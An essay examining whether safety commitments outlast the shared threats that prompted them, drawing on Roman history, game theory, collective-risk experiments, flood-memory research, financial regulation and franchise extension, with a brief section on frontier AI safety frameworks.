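# Do Safety Commitments Last When a Shared Threat Recedes?

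## What it means for a commitment to outlast its threat

Governments, companies and rival states often accept limits on themselves because they face the same danger. Allies promise to defend one another against a common enemy. Legislatures tighten safety rules after a disaster, and firms publish codes of conduct when they expect legislation. The danger and the promise rarely end together, and people have argued since antiquity about what happens to the promise when the danger ends first.

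The best-known ancient answer concerns Carthage, the North African city that Rome fought in three wars and destroyed in 146 BC. About a century later Sallust wrote in *The War with Jugurtha* that the Senate and people of Rome governed together with moderation while Carthage stood, because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". Once that fear was gone, he wrote, the nobles abused their position and the people their liberty, and the two parties tore the republic apart. The Latin phrase for this fear, *metus hostilis*, is now the usual name for the idea.

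The claim is shakier as history than it sounds. Paleo-Paz (2023), in *Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean*, traces it through all of the historian's works and finds that the date of the trouble keeps changing. In the earliest book, the fear ends with Carthage, but decline begins only when the general Sulla returns from the East some sixty years later. In the book on Jugurtha, discord begins as soon as the fear ends. In the last, civil conflict is rooted in human nature from the outset and breaks out whenever the enemy of the day disappears, after the Etruscans as well as after Carthage. A cause that may take effect at once or after sixty years is very hard to test. Appian's *Punic Wars* also suggests that the decline started while Carthage was still a threat. In that account, the senator Scipio Nasica wanted to spare Carthage so that fear of it might preserve a Roman discipline that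 was "already relaxing".

Nasica and Cato, who wanted Carthage destroyed, disagreed partly about what fear does to a state. According to Plutarch's *Marcus Cato* (1914 translation), Nasica probably saw fear of Carthage as a bridle on an unruly people. Cato thought that outside threats got in the way of reform, and that Romans should eliminate all of them so that they would be free to cure their failings at home.

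Polybius, writing *The Histories* while these events were recent, accepted half of what Sallust would later say. He thought that a common danger from abroad makes the parts of a state work together, and that prosperity afterwards makes them insolent. But he believed that Rome had a built-in remedy, because each part could block the others. The Senate could withhold supplies from a consul's army, the people could annul his peace terms, and a single tribune could stop the Senate from meeting. Each part would hold back for fear of the rest, whether or not Rome faced an enemy like Carthage. Paleo-Paz finds no such remedy in Sallust, for whom peace at home depended on happening to have an enemy.

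Roman nobles killed the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus in Polybius's own lifetime, which counts against Polybius's argument. The argument is still useful because it identifies something besides the original danger that could hold people to their commitments, namely what they would lose by breaking them. The modern term is exit cost, meaning a party's loss from abandoning a commitment, not counting any increase in the danger itself.

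In *Fear of Enemies and Collective Action*, Evrigenis (2008) defends the stronger version of the ancient thesis, arguing that political groups need an enemy to oppose. McNeil (2008), writing about the book, gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which set aside their enmity to fight Hitler and resumed it in peacetime. Counterexamples are also easy to find. NATO, which Western states formed against the Soviet Union, has outlived it by 35 years. To find out which commitments collapse when the threat goes, and why, we need more precise terms than "fear" and "discord".

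### Enemies, hazards and regulators

A shared external threat is a danger that several parties each expect to suffer from and that gives them a reason to cooperate. "External" here means that the danger lies outside the parties' quarrels with one another, though it need not come from outsiders.

Carthage and Nazi Germany were enemies, and enemies have intentions. They react to the alliance against them and can try to split it by offering one member a separate peace. They can also surrender, which gives everyone a date when the danger ended.

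Brown, in *St Augustine in the Anthropocene*, observes that present-day dangers often come from people's own behaviour, and that a tradition of political thought built around identifying and eliminating enemies is poorly suited to them. A hazard such as a reactor accident or an epidemic has no intentions and cannot surrender, so people have to infer its size from incidents and research. A long period without incidents may mean that the hazard has gone, that precautions are working, or only that people have been lucky.

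A shared threat can also be the prospect of punishment or regulation. Hollywood's studios adopted a common code for the content of films in 1930, in large part because they feared government censorship. This threat was to the studios themselves, and the officials who had created it could withdraw it regardless of how films were affecting the public. Parties who act on such a threat have reason to do enough to keep the regulator away, but no obvious reason to do more.

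Real safety commitments respond to a mix of threats. An airline fears both crashes and the regulator's response to them, and it can stop fearing the regulator while its aircraft remain as dangerous as before. So anyone who reports that the threat behind a safety promise has receded should specify which threat they mean.

### How a threat recedes

Perceived danger is how likely and how bad the parties believe a harm to be, and it can change while the real danger stays the same. Nasica seems to have understood the difference, since in Plutarch's account he judged Carthage too weak to conquer Rome but wanted Romans to keep fearing it. The distinction matters because a threat can recede in at least four ways, and a broken promise should be judged differently in each.

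A commitment may end because the threat is gone. After health authorities eradicated smallpox, for example, governments stopped vaccinating the general public against it. The parties should end a commitment once it has achieved its only purpose, unless the threat could return faster than they could rebuild the defence, or the commitment has become useful for something else.

A threat may also recede because the commitment itself is holding it down. Measles is rare in many countries because parents there vaccinate their children, and it returns where they stop. The low number of cases shows that the commitment is working, so a government would be wrong to treat it as a reason to stop. But while the commitment holds, this situation looks almost exactly like eradication. Telling the two apart requires evidence from places or periods in which the commitment lapsed, which do not always exist.

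A third possibility is that new evidence shows the danger was smaller than people feared. Most biologists came to think this about recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, after restricting their own experiments in the 1970s. Relaxing a rule for this reason reflects learning, while keeping it would hold back research and make the next warning less credible. Whether the change is justified depends on the quality of the evidence, including who produced it and whether they stood to gain from the answer, and on whether the rule was relaxed roughly in proportion to the fall in estimated danger.

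Finally, people may stop paying attention to a danger that has not shrunk. A town on a flood plain that has not flooded for thirty years is about as likely to flood next spring as it ever was, but the councillors who remember the last flood have retired and the levee budget now looks too large. Abandoning a commitment in these circumstances is a failure, because much of its purpose is to keep people acting after their attention has faded. If it lasts only as long as the fear that prompted it, it adds nothing to what the fear alone would have achieved. Economists and political scientists call a commitment credible when others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it even once doing so hurts its interests.

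The people involved will often disagree about which of these is happening, and they have a stake in the answer. A company that finds a safety rule expensive will tend to say that the evidence has changed, while the official who enforces it will tend to say that the rule is keeping everyone safe. Either may be right, so their claims need to be checked against how serious the danger was at the time, as far as that can be reconstructed.

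### What can end, and how

A commitment is a public undertaking to act, or refrain from acting, in the future. The weakest kind is a pledge, a statement of intention backed by little except the embarrassment of breaking it. A policy is a written rule that an organisation sets for itself, usually with staff and procedures to support it, and can rewrite when it likes. Treaties bind states under international law, but no world police force enforces them, and many contain an escape clause, which lets a party suspend or leave the agreement under stated conditions. Laws bind everyone in a jurisdiction, courts enforce them, and most stay in force until a legislature changes or repeals them.

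On average, laws constrain behaviour more than other kinds of commitment, but there are many exceptions. A company policy may constrain behaviour more than a law that no inspector enforces, if engineers believe in the policy and a manager who ignores it loses her job.

Reversal means that a commitment has ended in substance, and it takes four forms. The first is open repeal, such as when a legislature revokes a law, a state leaves a treaty, or a company retracts a pledge. The second is expiry, which requires no decision. A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its defenders must act to keep it. The third is weakening, where the commitment keeps its name but its text is changed to require less, for instance by replacing "shall" with "may". The fourth is non-application, where the text stays the same but those responsible fail to apply it.

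Failure to apply is the easiest form to miss, because the rule itself stays in place. In an invented example, a warehouse full of fireworks explodes in a port town. The council orders an inspection every six months of any warehouse that holds more than ten tonnes of explosives, and lets inspectors close a building immediately. The town has twenty such warehouses, so in the first year two inspectors make forty visits, and they close three buildings. Nothing explodes for the next five years. One inspector retires and the council leaves the post empty. The other takes on restaurant hygiene as well, and begins to accept forms that the owners fill in themselves. One owner puts up a partition, stores nine tonnes on each side, and persuades the town's lawyer that he now has two warehouses, each below the limit. Other owners copy him. By the tenth year, no inspector has entered a warehouse for two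 years, although the council has never repealed or changed the rule.

Political scientists have names for what happened in that town. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) describes two hidden forms of institutional change. In drift, a rule stays formally the same but its effects change because circumstances do, as when the workload grows and the staff does not. In conversion, the people who apply a rule use its ambiguities to turn it to other ends, as the lawyer did with the word "warehouse". *Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes active dismantling from dismantling by default, and both from symbolic dismantling, in which politicians make a show of cutting a policy but leave most of it working. This last case is the reverse of the port town's, so a loud announcement of repeal is not very good evidence that a commitment has ended, either.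 Visits, closures, budgets and staff numbers are better evidence than texts or speeches, although they are harder to find.

### Did the fading threat cause it?

When a commitment ends after a threat fades, the fading may not be the cause. A new government that had always disliked the rule may have come in, the cost of compliance may have risen, or a competitor who never made the promise may have started to win customers. Identifying the cause requires knowing whether the commitment would have ended when it did had the threat stayed as strong, which nobody can observe directly.

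American politics after the Cold War shows how the order of events can mislead us about their causes. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and over the next two decades Democrats and Republicans in Congress grew further apart on foreign policy, much as Sallust would have predicted. But during the same period, southern states were completing their move to the Republican Party, and Congress changed its procedures in ways that rewarded party discipline. Either change could have widened the gap even if the Soviet Union had survived.

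An experiment can separate such causes. *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States*, by Yeung and Xu, tested whether messages about a threat from China would reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, and found no measurable change on several indicators. The results also didn't support the opposite worry, that talk of foreign threats divides Americans further. Reading a message is much weaker than living through forty years of nuclear confrontation, so this hardly refutes the old idea that a common enemy unites people. But it suggests that this effect needs to be demonstrated in each case rather than assumed.

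Historians can't run experiments, but they can compare cases. A second port town might have had the same by-law and the same budget pressure, but a new explosion in the fourth year. If its inspections lapsed too, money is the more likely cause. If they continued, the fading of the threat in the first town looks much more important. Timing within a single case also helps. If a rule was already decaying when the danger was greatest, like the discipline in Appian's story, the end of the danger cannot explain all of the decay.

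No comparison can fully separate a receding threat from the other causes of a reversal, because the threat often acts through them. Owners who paid for inspections without complaint just after a fire find the same fee intolerable ten years later, and a candidate who promises to abolish it now wins votes. If neither the cost nor the election would have been enough to end the inspections during the scare, it would be a mistake to attribute the reversal to them alone. Commitments that survive need the same scrutiny, since a new threat may have replaced the old one.

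### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, so which companies qualify changes as the technology does. A legal definition has to be more precise. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Because fixed thresholds can become outdated, the act requires a state department to reconsider the definitions every year.

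A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Typically, the developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close to having that ability, the developer must protect it better against theft and misuse by customers. In many frameworks, the developer also promises to stop releasing or training the model if those protections are not ready. This promise is called a pause commitment.

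*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. All twelve policies provide for updates, so any of the companies could reverse a commitment by weakening the text. The California act now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publicly explain any material change within 30 days, but the developers still write the frameworks and choose the thresholds in them.

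## Why cooperation weakens when a common danger shrinks

Sallust blamed the Romans' character for their worse behavior once they had no enemy to fear. Economists can reach much the same conclusion without assuming that anyone's character changes.

1. Keeping a safety commitment costs each party something in every period, whether in money, time or lost sales.
2. Each party's restraint also protects the others, so a party that stops saves the whole cost but bears only part of the added danger.
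3. A party keeps its commitment as long as it expects to lose more by breaking it than it would save.
4. That expected loss comes mainly from the danger itself, both directly and because the other parties may stop protecting it in return.
5. When the danger shrinks, the cost of keeping the commitment stays about the same.

If perceived danger keeps falling, each party will eventually do better by breaking the commitment. This may well happen while the parties together would still gain from keeping it.

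People don't always recalculate whether to cooperate, and may continue from habit. A party that breaks a commitment may also face exit costs, such as fines or lost customers, besides the danger itself. But it helps to ignore both complications at first and see how much follows without them.

### Two firms and one explosion

Suppose two chemical firms own neighboring plants. Every year, each firm can pay *c* for safeguards. A firm that skips them adds a probability *p* of an explosion that year, which would cost both firms *L*. After an explosion, they rebuild and carry on.

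A firm that skips its safeguards saves *c* but adds *pL* to its own expected losses and another *pL* to its neighbour's. If *pL* is greater than *c*, the firm loses by skipping whatever its neighbour does, so it will keep its safeguards without any promise. If *pL* is between *c*/2 and *c*, each firm would save money by skipping alone, but if both skip, each faces an expected loss of 2*pL*, which is more than the safeguards cost. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *pL* is less than *c*/2, each firm's expected loss when both skip is less than the cost of its safeguards, so the two would be right to drop them.

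A promise therefore makes a difference only when *pL* is between *c*/2 and *c*. It can work in that range because the firms face each other again every year. Suppose each firm promises to keep its safeguards as long as the other does, and to drop them for good after the first breach. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a firm gives to next year's costs compared with this year's. A firm with a δ of 0.9 treats a loss of 10 next year like a loss of 9 today.

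A firm that keeps its promise forever pays *c* every year, which is equivalent to paying *c*/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats faces only *pL* in the first year, because its neighbour is still taking care. From the second year on, neither firm takes care, and it faces 2*pL* a year. Keeping the promise is at least as cheap if

*c*/(1 − δ) ≤ *pL* + 2δ*pL*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives *c* ≤ *pL*(1 + δ), and so

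δ ≥ *c*/(*pL*) − 1.

The table works this out for safeguards that cost 10 and an explosion that costs each firm 1,000.

| Danger added by each firm that skips (*p*) | Yearly loss to each firm if both skip | Saving in the first year from cheating | Loss in each later year | Discount factor required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | none (cheating costs 10) | 30 | none: no promise needed |
| 0.8% | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
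| 0.55% | 11 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.4% | 8 | 6 | none (each gains 2) | none is enough: dropping the safeguards is right |

When the danger falls from 0.8% to 0.55%, a drop of less than a third, the required discount factor more than triples. Cheating saves the firm more in the first year, because it avoids the same bill while taking on less risk. The punishment also gets weaker, because it consists of exposure to the neighbour's danger, which is now smaller.

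A discount factor can be low because of uncertainty about the future as well as impatience. A manager who sees a one-in-four chance that her firm will sell the plant next year should give next year's costs a weight of at most 0.75, however patient she is. That weight is more than enough to sustain cooperation if skipping safeguards carries a 0.8% yearly chance of an explosion, but too low if the chance is 0.55%. The threat of retaliation also works only if each firm can tell when the other has cheated. That requires someone to inspect the plants, because even at 0.8% a firm could skip its safeguards for an average of 125 years before causing an explosion.

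Promises matter only while *pL* lies between *c* and *c*/2, so this kind of promise can sustain the safeguards only until *pL* falls to half of *c*. Adding parties extends the range. Ten firms on one site would gain from keeping their safeguards until *pL* fell to a tenth of *c*. But nine firms would then have to threaten to abandon their own safeguards if the tenth cheated, and that threat is harder to believe.

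The analysis so far holds the cost of safeguards fixed. Only the ratio of *c* to *pL* matters, so if both fall in proportion, the incentives stay the same. At 0.4%, safeguards that cost 5 instead of 10 would again be worth having, and the required discount factor would be 0.25. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) reaches a similar result for large populations. In its model, risk, cost and the level of cooperation all affect one another, and people can sustain cooperation at low risk if the cost is very low. But the population can always end up with everyone free-riding, depending partly on how many people cooperate at the start. Lowering the cost of a precaution can therefore help sustain it as fear declines, but doesn't guarantee that it will last.

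### Groups that stand to lose everything

Real people may not calculate like these firms, so Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play a game for real money. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing everything they had left.

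Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

Players' expected earnings explain part of this drop, so the figures support the argument less strongly than they seem to. A player who gave a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. In a group where nobody gave anything, each player could expect to keep €4 on average at 90% risk, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. Failing therefore made financial sense for the groups at 10%, just as dropping safeguards does for the firms at 0.4%. The groups at 50% had nothing to gain on average from cooperating. Only the groups at 90% had a clear financial reason to cooperate, and half of them still missed the target.

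A better test needs a lower risk at which players still gain by cooperating. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*. They recruited 286 people in Spain to play a similar game once a day for 28 days, in groups of six that were reshuffled daily. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group had to contribute 300 points in total to be safe. The risk of losing everything after a failure was 90% for half of the experiment and 60% for the other half. At 60%, a player in a group that shared the burden equally kept 50 points, against an expected 40 in a group that gave nothing. Even so, groups reached the target only 48% of the time at the lower risk, compared with 75% at the higher. The average contribution was only slightly smaller at the lower risk, at 48 points against 52, but a group needed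 an average of 50 to reach the target.

This result fits the middle range of the two-firm model, where cooperation is worth having but people no longer sustain it reliably. It also suggests that a small drop in effort can do a lot of damage if safety depends on reaching a fixed level.

### A danger whose edge nobody can find

In both games, the players knew exactly how much they had to give. In real life, people often know that a limit exists but not where it is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this uncertainty undermines cooperation even when the danger has not shrunk.

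The 400 participants played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost money. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and that missing it would cost them €15 each, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Of the 20 groups that played with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they were certain to miss it, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of missing it. Average purchases fell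 from over 150 chips per group to fewer than 80.

The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips. If a player expects the others to buy theirs, holding back five expensive chips saves €5 but loses about €15, so cheating makes no sense. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by just one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs its buyer €1 but has an expected value of only €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. The firms are in the same position when *pL* is between *c*/2 and *c*.

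Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than other groups and pledged slightly more per person, but about four in five of their players then gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least as much as they had pledged. The players were all students at the same university, so a difference in honesty is unlikely to explain the result.

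Later experiments have confirmed the effect but suggest it is less absolute. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. No group avoided disaster even when the range was 140 to 160, but four in ten did when it was 145 to 155. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used a game of ten rounds, so that players could see whether others were keeping their pledges. Nine of ten groups reached a known target of $120. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten gave $120, but average giving fell only from $119 to $101.

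Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups better information about the threshold halfway through. Learning that it lay between $108 and $132 significantly raised contributions in the second half, and seven of ten groups reached $120. This success rate was higher than that of the uninformed groups, but with so few groups, the difference could be due to chance. A vaguer announcement, of $84 to $156, had no clear effect.

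These experiments suggest that cooperation can weaken when experts begin to disagree about where a danger starts, even if the danger would be just as bad as before. Conversely, a group that has reduced its efforts may renew them if someone can determine precisely enough where the danger starts.

### When only the perception changes

Firms and governments act on the danger they perceive. If the two chemical firms both believe that *p* is 0.4% when it is really 2%, they will drop their safeguards and each lose 40 a year to save 10. To show that this happens in practice, we need a case where behaviour changed while the real danger and the price of protection stayed the same.

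American flood insurance comes close. The federal government sets premiums from flood maps and engineering data and does not raise them in response to a flood. Between 1996 and 2005, they rose by roughly 1% a year in real terms. Homeowners decide every year whether to renew. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance in communities before and after large regional floods, assuming that each community's chance of flooding was constant. The number of policies per person rose after a flood, peaked a year later at 9% above its level in the year before the flood, and then declined steadily. After nine years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same spike and decline followed another flood in the same place.

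These homeowners were probably not learning about their true risk, because most communities had decades of flood records, to which one more flood added little. Insurance also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The rise was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories. Gallagher considers two explanations for the later decline. Residents may forget, or they may move away and be replaced by newcomers who don't consider floods from before they arrived. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed high for longer in shrinking ones, which supports the second explanation. But counties with more migration showed no significantly different pattern, so the question remains open. Both explanations lead to the same practical problem for organisations, whose staff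 also leave and are replaced.

The choice of where to found a village is harder to reverse than a decision to drop an insurance policy, and it leaves a much longer record. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examines 1,293 settlements founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries, during which seven extreme floods struck the Vltava region. In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the nearest watercourse than before. In the next 25 years, they built about as low as they had before the flood.

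Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses, but their evidence is less clear-cut. New settlements also moved uphill outside the Vltava region, and by more than within it. The share of settlements inside the flood zones did not differ significantly before and after floods. The founders may also have remembered the floods but settled near the river because they needed water every day and would face a great flood once in a lifetime at most. Still, the general pattern of caution followed by a return to the river is hard to explain unless concern faded somewhat.

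*The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters* fits a model to the history of flooding in Dresden and estimates that, without a flood, public awareness halves in about 17 years and preparedness in about 35. Earlier research had put the half-life of awareness at seven to ten years. By 2002, when Dresden had its first flood in more than half a century, awareness and preparedness had both fallen almost to nothing. Preparedness probably outlasts awareness because a flood wall stays up after people forget why they built it, though it eventually needs maintenance.

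Suppose that *p* stays at 2% and both firms know this at first, but their perception of it halves every 17 years, the slower of these estimates. For 17 years, each firm keeps its safeguards out of self-interest. For up to 17 more, a promise can keep them in place, though this requires more and more patience. After 34 years, both firms believe the safeguards waste money and, despite the promise, drop protections that were saving each of them 30 a year. Only a new explosion, or someone whose job is to keep measuring *p*, would correct their belief.

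Memory can also last unusually long when people maintain it. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identified 16 major events, of which only one, the Magdalena Flood, survived in public memory, possibly because it was the first for which German towns put up many flood marks and plaques on prominent buildings. Chroniclers also gave it more attention, and historians had less evidence about the others, so the marks and plaques may not be the full explanation.

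### Financial rules after a crisis

Flood insurance and village sites are private choices. The most extensive evidence on public rules comes from finance, where governments often intervene after a crash. In *Financial Crises and Liberalization*, Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019) followed 94 countries from 1973 to 2015. They measured how free each country's financial system was from government control with an index from 0 to 1 that averages seven policy areas, including credit controls, state ownership of banks and banking supervision.

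Governments tightened financial controls after banking crises, but the tightening did not last. The index fell by about 0.02 after a crisis and stayed there for roughly three years. Governments then began to loosen controls again, and within five or six years they had caught up with countries that had not had a crisis. A decade after the crisis, some had freer financial systems than those countries.

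The details only partly support reading this as a cycle of fear and forgetting. The effect was small relative to the average index of 0.58, and the economists found no clear evidence of it in the European Union, where the sample was small and common rules may have limited what governments could do. More importantly, ownership changed the most. Governments took over failing banks and sold them again within about six years, as they should once an emergency is over.

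Banking supervision, the part of the index most like a safety rule, barely tightened after crises. There was weak evidence that governments relaxed it a few years later, and Saka and colleagues suggest that banks may have lobbied for this once the public had forgotten the harm. In *Financial crises and the dynamics of financial de-liberalisation* (2019), a shorter account of the same research, they favour the explanation that governments use intervention as a temporary tool and withdraw it when the pressure eases.

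The study shows that crisis measures in finance are usually short-lived. Its index counts the sale of a rescued bank and the removal of a prudent limit on lending as steps in the same direction, so the study does not show that governments abandoned protections they still needed.

### Can cooperation become a habit?

So far the parties have been free to reconsider in every period. Critics of this approach point out that people who have cooperated for years may carry on because cooperating has come to seem normal, or because they expect their colleagues to disapprove if they stop. If so, cooperation could continue after the danger that prompted it has disappeared.

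Some laboratory evidence supports them. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some played games that were likely to last many rounds, which rewarded cooperation, while others played games that were likely to end almost at once, which rewarded cheating. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, where the earlier incentives no longer applied. Those who had played the longer games gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfish behaviour. The habit had carried over into a new situation, although only minutes had passed.

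Szekely and colleagues observed their participants for longer. Half played for 14 days at 90% risk before it fell to 60%, and the other half faced the two risks in the opposite order. On the first day after the drop, the first group gave an average of 49.3 points, about 2.6 more than the other group had been giving after two weeks at 60%. Norms seemed to explain the difference, because players at high risk agreed more closely about what everyone should give. But the first group's contributions then fell by a third of a point per day, a rate that would erase the difference in about eight days.

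Even this modest delay did not appear again. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment exactly during the first year of Covid-19, with 293 new people from the same population. When the risk fell, contributions dropped immediately to 45.2 points, below the 50.0 that people gave at the same risk without having experienced the higher one. The share of groups that reached the target fell from 78% before the change to 31% after it, compared with a fall from 82% to 47% in 2018.

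Vriens and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had taught people to see precautions as something to adopt or drop as the risk changes, but they had no data to test this. Most of the other findings from 2018 held up, including that people give more when they believe others expect it of them. Norms therefore do influence behaviour, but a norm formed under high risk does not seem to reliably protect cooperation after the risk falls. Szekely and colleagues had themselves recommended adding some form of enforcement once the danger declines, because norms start to weaken then.

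War provides the strongest evidence for lasting habits. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, also from 2016, Bauer and colleagues reviewed studies of people who had lived through wars in countries including Sierra Leone, Georgia and Tajikistan. According to Vriens and colleagues' summary of the review, 16 papers used experimental games, and in these, people more affected by war violence were consistently more cooperative than those less affected. Many of the researchers collected their data years after the fighting, so this cooperation had outlasted the threat by far more than eight days.

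But war differs from most shared dangers in ways that probably matter. It can last for years, it kills relatives and neighbours, and survivors may depend on one another long after a ceasefire. People don't have these experiences when they have only read about a danger or when their precautions have prevented it. Even the pandemic did not measurably raise average contributions in the Spanish game, although they may have had little room to rise. People who become more willing to help others may also still fail to keep a particular promise. For example, someone who shares food with her neighbours because of what they went through together may still vote to close the air-raid shelter.

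### Who gains when cooperation lasts

Bauer and colleagues also found some indication that war makes people more cooperative mainly towards members of their own group. If so, the lasting cooperation mostly benefits fellow villagers or others on the same side, while former enemies gain little and may even be worse off, since a more united group can fight better. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that war makes people more cooperative in general.

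Even within a group, lasting cooperation is not always a benefit. Szekely and colleagues warn that if the risk fell below 50% in a game like theirs, a norm of giving could make everyone poorer. The two chemical firms would also be poorer if they kept their safeguards out of habit at a risk of 0.4%, because each would be paying 10 a year to avoid a loss of 8.

That calculation leaves out everyone outside the firms. If an explosion would also cost the nearby town 1,000, then at a 0.4% risk the firms and the town together lose 24 a year on average when both firms skip their safeguards, while the safeguards cost only 20. Dropping them would still make sense for the firms, but the town would have good reason to object. In such a case, the habit of keeping the safeguards benefits people who never made the promise and cannot enforce it.

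The same trust can also harm the town. Managers who learned to rely on one another while they feared explosions could later use that trust to fix prices or jointly oppose a stricter safety law.

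## Reforms conceded to a temporary threat

The two chemical firms were equals, and each could punish the other for cheating. But a king's subjects may have leverage over him only while an enemy army is near and he needs their sons and taxes, or while they could plausibly overthrow him. If he wins their cooperation by promising them something later, they will have lost the means to enforce the promise by the time he is supposed to keep it.

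Subjects who foresee this should ask for something the king cannot easily take back. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to model why European elites gave poorer men the vote in the nineteenth century. Like a king's wartime helpers, the poor needed a promise that would outlast the threat that produced it. Unlike a foreign war, though, revolution is not a danger that the two sides share, since the poor would carry it out.

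### Why the poor demand the vote

In the model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In most years the poor are too weak or disorganised to revolt, but each year there is a probability *q* that a revolt would succeed, perhaps because of a depression or a lost war. Everyone can see when such a year has come. The elite then either give the poor the vote or keep power and decide how much money to transfer to them. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt.

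The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so they will make any concession needed to prevent one. The poor would gain from a revolution, but the fighting would destroy part of the economy.

Suppose that a poor person earns 10 a year, and that the highest workable tax would add 5 to this. After a revolution, each poor person would receive 13 a year for good. The elite can offer the full 5 in a year when revolt is possible, which makes 15. But they have no reason to pay anything in a quiet year, and the poor know it. Averaged over the future, with later years discounted, the elite's best offer is therefore worth

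10 + 5 × [1 − δ(1 − *q*)]

a year, where δ is the discount factor. The bracket gives the weight of the years in which the elite will actually pay. If δ is 0.9, the present year has a weight of 0.1 and the elite will certainly pay in it. All later years together have a weight of 0.9, and the elite will pay in a fraction *q* of them.

If revolt is possible in four years out of five, the offer is worth 14.1 a year. This is more than 13, so the poor take the money and the elite stay in power. The elite actually need to pay only about 3.7 in each dangerous year instead of 5. If revolt is possible in only one year out of twenty, the offer is worth 10.7, and the poor will revolt unless they get something better. The vote is better, because the poor are the majority and can set the highest tax every year, which gives them 15 whether or not they could still revolt.

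In general, if the poor earn *y*, the largest possible transfer is *T* and a revolution would give them *R* a year, transfers alone are enough when

*y* + *T*[1 − δ(1 − *q*)] ≥ *R*.

With the numbers above, this requires *q* to be at least 0.56. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the proposition that contains this cutoff, but both examples are far enough from the cutoff that their results still hold.

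A rare threat can therefore produce a more lasting reform than a frequent one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany's rulers introduced social insurance in the late nineteenth century but kept control of the government, while the British and French elites shared power. Germany had the strongest socialist party in Europe, and the British and French elites faced weaker labour movements. German men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from the 1870s, but the parliament could not appoint ministers, so their votes gave them little control over policy.

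### Does the model fit the history?

Some of the British evidence fits Acemoglu and Robinson's thesis well. In the 1850s, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need for it. Parliament passed a much larger reform in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. The 1832 Reform Act is more disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, telling Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne, 2024) argues that they misinterpret Grey and that his statements do not support their thesis.

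The model can be tested in Russia, where Tsar Alexander II created elected local councils in 365 districts in 1864 and fixed the number of seats for peasants in each. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) found that peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often over the previous 13 years, as the model predicts. But the model also implies that frequent unrest should have won peasants more benefits where they had no council, because the authorities there had to keep placating them. Dower and colleagues tested this with the growth of rural schooling and found the opposite. The government may simply have given less power to the people it feared most.

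Many rulers never made a deliberate bargain. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman examined every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice might explain up to about a third. In most of the others, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and lost control through their own mistakes.

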